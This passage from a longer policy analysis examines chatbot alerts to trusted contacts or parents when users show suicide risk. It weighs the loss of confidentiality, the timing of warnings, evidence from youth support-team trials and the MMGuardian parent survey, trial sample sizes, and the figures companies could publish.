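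Someone who leaves for a chatbot that alerts nobody may also lose helpline links and end up with a product that is worse at noticing risk. If many vulnerable users switched, the first company's figures would show fewer dangerous conversations and fewer missed cases, even though those users were worse off. Market-wide rules would reduce this problem, but they could not reach every small app or every model that people run on their own computers.

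The loss is also different when a user hides suicidal thoughts from a chatbot, because the user misses a conversation of uncertain value rather than the treatment a patient would miss by hiding them from a therapist.

Suppose a share *s* of enrolled people at risk stop confiding because of the alerts, and the company sends an alert for three-quarters of the rest. If *B* is the average benefit of an alert and *L* is the average loss to a person who stops confiding, alerts do more good than harm when 0.75 × (1 − *s*) × *B* is greater than *s* × *L*.

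If disclosure fell by seven-eighths, as in Lothen-Kline's study, 875 people would stop disclosing and the company would send about 94 alerts. To outweigh the harm, each alert would have to do more than nine times as much good as each lost disclosure did harm. If disclosure fell by 36%, as among the National Guard, 360 people would stop disclosing and the company would send 480 alerts, so each alert would need to do only three-quarters as much good as each lost disclosure did harm. Neither rate comes from chatbot users, so the confidentiality argument remains unsettled. A company could narrow the range by comparing how often enrolled users mention suicide before and after they enrol, and by checking whether they keep using the chatbot for other things.

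### When to tell the user

| When the user learns of an alert | Effect on trust | Chance to object |
|---|---|---|
| At sign-up | Prevents a later surprise, but some people hold back from the start and others forget | Wide, though the crisis is still imaginary |
| At the moment of risk | Honest when it matters most, but can feel like a threat | Real only if the user can answer before anyone acts |
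| After the alert | Users speak freely until the first alert, then may feel tricked | None, except about future alerts |

Telling people at sign-up respects their choice most fully, since they can decline or pick another product before disclosing anything. It also seems to be what users want. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people rated openness about the limits of privacy above emotional warmth, and young Australians in workshops run by Poulsen and colleagues wanted a chatbot to explain its data practices at the start. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of minors, found that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make adolescents more willing to disclose.

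The explanation has to be specific to help. "We may share information to keep you safe" could mean a text to a friend or a visit from the police, and a frightened reader will assume the police. A company could instead say who might be contacted, what would prompt the contact, and what that person would not see. But most people sign up to get help with homework or email and will have forgotten the explanation by the time they are in crisis, as many Bristol students forgot what they had chosen.

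A warning at the moment of risk, like the one ChatGPT gives before it reviews a case for Trusted Contact, reaches users when the information matters to them. By then they have already disclosed something, so the warning can only discourage further disclosures. Some participants in Poulsen's workshops feared that telling users about a detected risk could upset them and drive them away from the service. Most still thought that withholding this information was disempowering and wrong.

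How users take the warning probably depends on whether they can do anything about it. Instead of saying "We may contact your sister", which leaves the user waiting, the chatbot can ask, "Would you like to message her yourself, or is there someone else we should tell?" This gives the user a part in the decision, much as the better therapists did for the adolescents Fox describes. An adult's clear refusal should normally stop the message unless they seem about to act. A teenager should have less power to veto an alert but the same chance to explain.

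Telling users only after alerting someone is hard to defend as a routine practice, because it keeps them candid by hiding the consequence and leaves them no way to correct a mistake. It makes sense when warning the user first could put another person in danger, or when the user has stopped responding and needs help urgently.

Even if the chatbot warned the user about an alert, it should send a follow-up message telling them exactly what the alert contained. Otherwise a teenager may believe that her mother has read the whole conversation when the alert contained only two sentences.

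## Whether telling a third party reduces harm

The case for overriding someone's wish for privacy depends on alerts doing some good. As of early December 2026, no chatbot company or outside group appears to have published what happened to users after an alert. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption", which describes enrolment rather than results. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether alerts arrive, but its testers were only posing as teenagers in danger, so the tests could not show whether alerts help.

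Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research on chatbots and young people in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*. They found no study that had followed young users over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk or their willingness to seek help. They want researchers to study, among other questions, whether young people are better off after a chatbot encourages them to tell a trusted adult. All four authors work for Crisis Text Line, which has a stake in how chatbots hand users over to people, but their finding that the studies are missing does not depend on that.

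The number of alerts sent does not show whether alerting someone reduces harm. MMGuardian, a paid app that lets parents monitor a child's phone, has flagged more than 1.5 million cases of potential imminent suicide risk, but nobody outside the company has validated the software. A higher count can also result from a less accurate classifier. In the earlier example with 12 million users, the less accurate classifier led to many more notices without finding any more people at risk.

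Asking users a week after an alert whether they feel better would not show whether the alert helped. Alerts go out when users are most distressed, and suicidal crises often pass, so many users would feel better even if the recipient had never read the message.

### Parents who received an alert from an app

The closest evidence on sudden messages to untrained people comes from MMGuardian's customers. Burke, Bettis and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Parents' Immediate Reactions to Digital Suicide Risk Alerts*, surveyed 217 American parents, most of them within two days of an alert about their child. About a third had not heard of any risk before the alert.

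About 70% of parents looked at the alert within five minutes, and 88% within an hour. Their most common responses included telling the child they loved them and talking to find out more. About three-quarters asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Few punished the child or ignored the alert. Most parents (62%) thought the alert had improved their relationship with the child, although about a quarter said it had damaged the child's trust in them.

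These results probably make the alerts look better than they are. The researchers left out parents whom the alert had not worried at all, and parents who missed it or handled it badly had less reason to answer a survey. The researchers did not survey the children. They also had no comparison group, so the study cannot show whether the alerts made any child safer.

The message was also less surprising than one from ChatGPT might be. These parents were paying for surveillance and had received an average of about 15 suicide alerts each. Almost two-thirds of the children were already in treatment, so many parents had a therapist they could call. A parent who linked accounts to set quiet hours and then gets a single alert from OpenAI may respond quite differently.

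### Adults whom suicidal teenagers chose

The trials most like Trusted Contact took place among teenagers in American psychiatric hospitals. Cheryl King of the University of Michigan and her colleagues asked suicidal patients to name people they wanted to support them after they went home. *Youth-Nominated Support Team for suicidal adolescents (Version 1)* (2006) reports a trial that randomly assigned 289 patients to usual treatment with or without this programme. After six months, the programme had made no overall difference to suicidal thoughts or attempts. Girls who received it reported a larger fall in suicidal thoughts than other girls, but a result for one subgroup is weak evidence when the trial as a whole showed no effect.

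The second version, YST-II, allowed only adults as supporters and lasted three months. The trial covered 448 patients aged 13 to 17 who had attempted suicide or seriously considered it in the previous four weeks. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II Program* (2019), the patients named an average of 3.4 adults each from their families, schools and communities.

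A mental health professional met the adults for about an hour and discussed the teenager's difficulties and treatment, the warning signs of suicide, emergency services and how to talk with adolescents. Staff then phoned the adults every week and urged them to contact the teenager weekly.

Six weeks into a trial of the Youth-Nominated Support Team-Version II (YST-II), teenagers with supporters had fewer suicidal thoughts than the others. By 12 months the difference had disappeared, and the programme had not measurably reduced depression or suicide attempts. The US Justice Department rated it "No Effects" in 2014, according to the programme's entry in CrimeSolutions, the department's catalogue of evaluated programmes.

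King, Arango and colleagues (2019), in *Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents*, later searched national death records 11 to 14 years after the patients had joined the trial. Thirteen of the 225 patients in the comparison group had died, compared with two of the 223 in the programme. The Justice Department then changed its rating of the programme to "Promising".

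Eight of the 13 deaths in the comparison group were drug overdoses. Three were suicides, compared with one in the programme group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the overdoses may have been unrecognised suicides, but the trial cannot show that the programme prevented suicide.

Even the difference in deaths from any cause is uncertain. The comparison group's death rate was 6.6 times as high, but with only 15 deaths, the data are compatible with a ratio from 1.5 to 29. The researchers had not chosen mortality as a main outcome in advance, and a study that examines many outcomes will sometimes find a large difference by chance. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that reviews such trials, therefore wants another team to repeat the trial.

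If the effect is real, the supporters' encouragement may have kept some teenagers in treatment. Over the first year, the programme group attended more therapy sessions (26.2 on average, compared with 22.5) and was twice as likely to have outpatient treatment for drugs or alcohol (12.1%, compared with 6.0%). The programme group had reported more drug use at the start, so a healthier starting point does not explain its fewer overdoses.

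Like YST-II, Trusted Contact lets people choose their own supporters, but the two have little else in common. OpenAI gives the contact a short notice and a page of advice, with no training or follow-up call. If each weekly call in YST-II took 15 minutes, staff would have spent about four hours on each adult, or nearly 14 hours on each teenager's supporters. Those adults also knew about the danger from the start and kept in touch even in weeks without a crisis, whereas a trusted contact may first learn of the danger from the notice. The mortality finding is therefore an argument for organising support over several months, but it provides very little evidence about the effect of a text message.

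### Safety plans and caring messages

A safety plan also names friends and relatives, but it is up to the person at risk to contact them. *The experiences of consumers, clinicians and support persons* lists the plan's usual six parts: recognising warning signs, coping alone, seeking company as a distraction, asking trusted people for help, contacting professionals, and limiting access to anything dangerous. A clinician normally works through these with the patient, so the patient has already thought about whom to call before deciding to do so.

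The evidence is better for adults than for teenagers. *Exploring the experiences of mental health professionals* describes a study in which adult patients who made a safety plan and received follow-up calls were half as likely as others to show suicidal behaviour over six months. The study was not randomised, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The calls may also have mattered more than the plan.

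*Safety Planning Interventions for Suicide Prevention in Children and Adolescents* (Albaum, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) combined five studies of young people and found no reduction in suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or returns to hospital. The studies were small, with 36 to 250 participants, so they may have missed a modest benefit, and all had a moderate or high risk of bias. But most involved parents, so the lack of a clear effect is discouraging for parental alerts.

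One of those studies tested a single crisis session in an emergency department with a suicidal teenager's family. *Effectiveness of emergency department-based and initiated youth suicide prevention interventions* reports that families who had the session were functioning about half a standard deviation better at the last follow-up. The teenagers' suicidal thoughts did not differ from the comparison group's. An alert could likewise bring a family closer, as many MMGuardian parents reported, without making the child less suicidal.

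Caring contacts are short messages of concern that a health service sends to the person at risk, usually over one or two years. *Exploring the Impact of the Caring Contacts Intervention* describes them as expressing unconditional care, so the person doesn't have to reply or do anything else. In the original trial, Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom studied 845 people who had left psychiatric hospital and refused further treatment. Those who received letters had a lower suicide rate over the first two years.

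Later trials have been less consistent. *Brief interventions in suicide prevention across the continuum of care* cites a review of further studies that found no overall effect on suicide. At two years, two studies found a reduction and one found an increase. *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes a more recent trial of sending the messages by text to suicidal military personnel. Recipients were less likely to have any suicidal thoughts over the following year, and less likely to attempt suicide.

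The most encouraging result comes from *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* (Homan, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026), a review of 36 randomised trials with adults who had already attempted suicide. The trials tested a wider range of help: brief therapy, phone calls, letters and combinations of these. The odds of another attempt were 28% lower with such help. If 10% of people would otherwise have made another attempt, about 7.4% would do so with this help.

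This shows that fairly cheap contact can prevent suicide attempts, at least among people who have recently made one. But the health services knew about the attempt and contacted the patient directly. A chatbot alert goes to someone else, and depends on that person making contact and knowing what to say. Chatbot companies could follow the tested approach more closely by sending a series of caring messages to users who have been in danger and agree to receive them. This would involve no third party, so it would also be available to people who have nobody to name.

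### Putting dangerous things out of reach

A parent can lock away or remove things a child might use to hurt themselves, which no chatbot can do. About a third of the parents Burke and colleagues surveyed did so after an alert. The researchers cite evidence that limiting access to such things reduces suicide, describe the research on young people as promising, and note that parents are essential to restricting access at home.

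If this step works, then unlike conversation it protects a teenager who refuses to talk. It also lasts beyond the first evening. OpenAI's advice for trusted contacts does not mention it, though one added sentence would be enough.

But a clinician teaching a parent can ask what is in the house, who has the keys and whether the other parent will agree, which a sentence of instructions cannot do. A trusted contact who lives elsewhere may only be able to suggest the precaution to the user. A third of parents acted without instructions. Companies could test whether clearer instructions increase that share, but they should not assume that every parent would then act.

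### Where people drop out before an alert can help

An alert helps only if several things go right in succession. The table follows 10,000 people at risk through an imaginary system.

| Stage | Share who pass it | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The user has enrolled | 5% | 500 |
| The software flags the conversation | 80% | 400 |
| A reviewer confirms the concern | 80% | 320 |
| The recipient reaches the user in time | 70% | 224 |
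| The recipient's response helps | 50% | 112 |

With these five invented rates, about 1.1% of the people at risk benefit, even though every stage after enrolment works at least half the time. "Helps" means that the user ends up better off than they would have been without the alert.

Enrolment is the stage to improve first. Perfect detection alone would increase the number of people helped from 112 to 140, as would perfect review alone. If every recipient reached the user in time, the number would be 160, and if every response helped, it would be 224. Perfecting all four of these stages would help 500 people, while raising enrolment to 25% alone would help 560.

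People who enrol only when prompted might benefit less, perhaps because they name the first person who comes to mind. Even if recipients helped these additional users only half as often, the total would still be 336, three times the original number.

A company could probably raise enrolment easily by mentioning the trusted contact feature at sign-up, which ChatGPT did not do when NPR tested it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone in distress, but that person may need help sooner than a friend accepts, which can take a week. Some people at risk do want a trusted contact. Ursula Whiteside, who runs the suicide prevention charity Now Matters Now, told NPR that people in her peer support groups had asked for one they could set up while thinking clearly. But these people already accept support from others, so they may be easier to enrol than someone who has told nobody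 they are struggling.

The last stage most needs measuring because its 50% figure is a pure guess, whereas software tests can estimate detection and delivery records can show how quickly messages arrive. If the true figure were zero, enrolling more people would only expose more people to the harms. The table also leaves out people who were not in danger and users who stop confiding because of the alerts.

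Helping someone also doesn't necessarily prevent a suicide attempt, because that person might not have made one. If 5% of the 10,000 would attempt suicide over the following year, there would be 500 attempts. Even if help always prevented an attempt, helping 112 people would prevent about six of them.

### How large a trial would have to be

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out whether alerts prevent attempts. The simplest design would take enrolled people at high risk and switch alerts on for a random half. If *p*₁ is the share who attempt suicide without alerts and *p*₂ the share who do so with them, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

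*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real difference and 5% chance of finding one where none exists. If alerts cut attempts from 5% to 4%, the formula gives about 6,700 people per group, or roughly 7,000 after allowing for a few dropouts. The drop to 4% is a hopeful assumption, because attempts among enrolled users in the imaginary system above would fall to 3.9% only if every successful response prevented an attempt.

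The 36 trials in the review by Homan and colleagues were all much smaller. The largest group had 945 people, and the trials had 9,552 in total.

#### Inviting people at random

A company could instead randomise the invitation by showing half of the participants, chosen at random, a screen that explains Trusted Contact and offers to set it up. The others could still find the feature in their settings, as they can now. Researchers would compare everyone who saw the screen, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not see it.

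Comparing enrolled users with everyone else would be easier but misleading. People who enrol have somebody they trust, which may protect them even if OpenAI never sends a notice. Some may also enrol because they have nearly died before, which would put them in more danger than average. Random invitation avoids both problems because the invited and uninvited groups start out alike.

Some of the trials Homan and colleagues reviewed used a related approach, the Zelen design, in which researchers assign people to groups before asking for their consent to treatment. For the same reason, the reviewers counted each person in the group to which they had been randomly assigned.

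The drawback is that this design needs far more people. If the invitation raises enrolment by only ten percentage points, it makes no difference to nine in ten of those invited. A fall from 5% to 4% among the remaining tenth becomes a fall from 5% to 4.9% in the whole group. Because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a difference one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many people, or roughly 750,000 per group.

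If a more persuasive invitation raised enrolment by 40 percentage points, only about 45,000 people per group would be needed. Peer workers raised completion by nearly 50 points in the French trial of psychiatric advance directives, so an increase that large is possible with personal help. A single screen would probably do less.

These figures also assume that all participants are at high risk. A company could recruit such people through hospitals and clinics, but finding 1.5 million that way is unrealistic. Inviting ordinary users and studying only those whose conversations its software later flags would make the comparison unreliable. People who know a friend may be told might write less about suicide, and the flagged users in the two groups would then no longer be alike.

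The sound alternative is to compare all invited users with all uninvited users, most of whom will never be in danger. If 0.5% of them would attempt suicide in a year, and the effect of alerts and the ten-point rise in enrolment stayed the same, the trial would need nearly eight million people per group, which OpenAI could recruit but no university could.

#### What smaller trials could show

Most companies should begin with the stages they can test quickly. Suppose 76% of parents ask directly about suicide after an alert, as in the MMGuardian study, and a clearer message would raise this to 85%. A trial with about 300 alerts per group could detect the improvement. Similar trials could compare a phone call with an email, or test whether instructions lead more parents to lock dangerous things away.

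Such results would improve the alerts but would not prove that they save lives. YST-II is a reason for caution because its intervention led teenagers to attend more treatment but did not reduce their suicidal thoughts at 12 months.

### Whether it is fair to withhold alerts

Switching alerts off at random for enrolled users would break a promise to them. Researchers normally justify a trial on the grounds that nobody knows which group will do better, and that is true of alerts, which could plausibly help or harm. But a user who has named her sister as a contact may have stopped making other plans because she believes her sister will be told. She could agree to a trial in which the alert might not be sent, but those who agree may not be typical users, and a parent would be right to hesitate before agreeing for a 13-year-old.

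The invitation trial avoids most of this difficulty because everyone who enrols gets the full feature and nobody loses anything they have now. Inviting a random half would also give more people a chance to enrol than the present arrangement does. If a company planned to invite everyone anyway, it could invite them in random order over a year and compare the early groups with the late ones.

Another option is to send every alert and randomise the support that comes with it. Half the recipients could get only the usual message, and half could also get a call from a counsellor within the hour and another the next day. This would test whether giving recipients more support, like the training and follow-up that made YST-II so different from Trusted Contact, helps. It would not show whether the message alone does any good.

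California's SB 1119 may narrow these choices because, once it takes effect, a company could not withhold a parental notice that the law requires. Whatever the design, an independent committee should monitor the results as they arrive and stop the trial if one group is clearly doing worse.

### Health records and the harms to count

Interviewing a million people would be difficult, and those who had fared worst might not answer. In YST-II, researchers could not assess about a fifth of the 448 teenagers at 12 months, but King and colleagues later checked death records for all of them. Hospital records can similarly be used to track suicide attempts. *SAFETEL*, a British pilot trial of safety planning with 120 patients, used electronic patient records to count returns to hospital for suicidal behaviour over six months.

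Linking such records to chatbot accounts is harder. Hospitals record a patient's full name and date of birth, but an account may have only a nickname and an email address. Participants would need to supply their details and agree to the link before the company assigns them to a group, because people who had already seen the invitation might be more or less willing to agree than those who had not. If one user in ten consented, a trial of 1.5 million people would require asking 15 million.

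Linking chats to hospital records would also combine two of the most sensitive records a person has. An independent body could match them and give the researchers only a group label and an outcome, without showing OpenAI the hospital records or the hospital the chats.

Hospital records could make a successful alert look harmful. They would include a visit where a friend brought in a suicidal user before an attempt, but not an attempt that a user survived alone at home because no one knew of the danger. Researchers should therefore count treatment for injuries separately from visits for assessment, and ask a random sample of participants about attempts that didn't lead to a hospital visit.

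Deaths belong in the results, but they are too rare to be the main measure. The other harms to count are:

- violence, threats or loss of housing after an alert;
- police visits and involuntary hospital stays that began with a frightened recipient;
- lost trust, as reported by the user and not only by the parent;
- users who stop mentioning suicide, remove their contact or leave the service;
- distress among recipients.

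A trial that follows only the users could miss serious harm to the people alerted to help them. More than half the parents in the MMGuardian study had themselves had suicidal thoughts at some time, and 22% had attempted suicide. Many blamed themselves after the alert. These parents may be unusual.

### What companies should publish

Companies do not need to wait for a trial to publish figures for each stage. Zuromski and colleagues point out that platforms hold the data on whether users act on referrals, and that outside researchers cannot get it. The same is true of most figures about alerts. OpenAI could include them in the Community Safety Report it plans for early 2027, and Meta could publish them alongside its count of referrals. The most useful would be:

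- how many users the company invited, how many enrolled, and how many still have an active contact or linked parent;
- the share enrolled among users whose conversations the software flags, since enrolment in the whole population may hide low enrolment among those in danger;
- how many flags reviewers confirm, and how many real cases clinicians find in a random sample of conversations that the software did not flag;
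- the time from the user's message to the alert, including the slowest tenth of cases;
- how many recipients opened the alert within an hour, and how many reached the user;
- what recipients and users reported afterwards, with the share who replied;
- how often reviewers withheld an alert because the recipient seemed dangerous, and how often a user complained that an alert had caused harm.

Companies should give these figures separately for teenagers and adults, and by language and country where the numbers are large enough to protect privacy. An average could hide the fact that a system works well in English but hardly at all in Portuguese.

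They should also define each figure and keep that definition in every report. If OpenAI counted a notice as "delivered" in one report when it left the company's servers, and in the next only when the contact opened it, performance would appear to get worse even if nothing had changed.

A company that runs a trial of alerts should register the main outcome and the analysis before recruiting anyone, and let independent researchers publish the result whatever it is. If the company has advertised alerts as a safety feature, it has a strong incentive not to publish a trial in which they made no difference.
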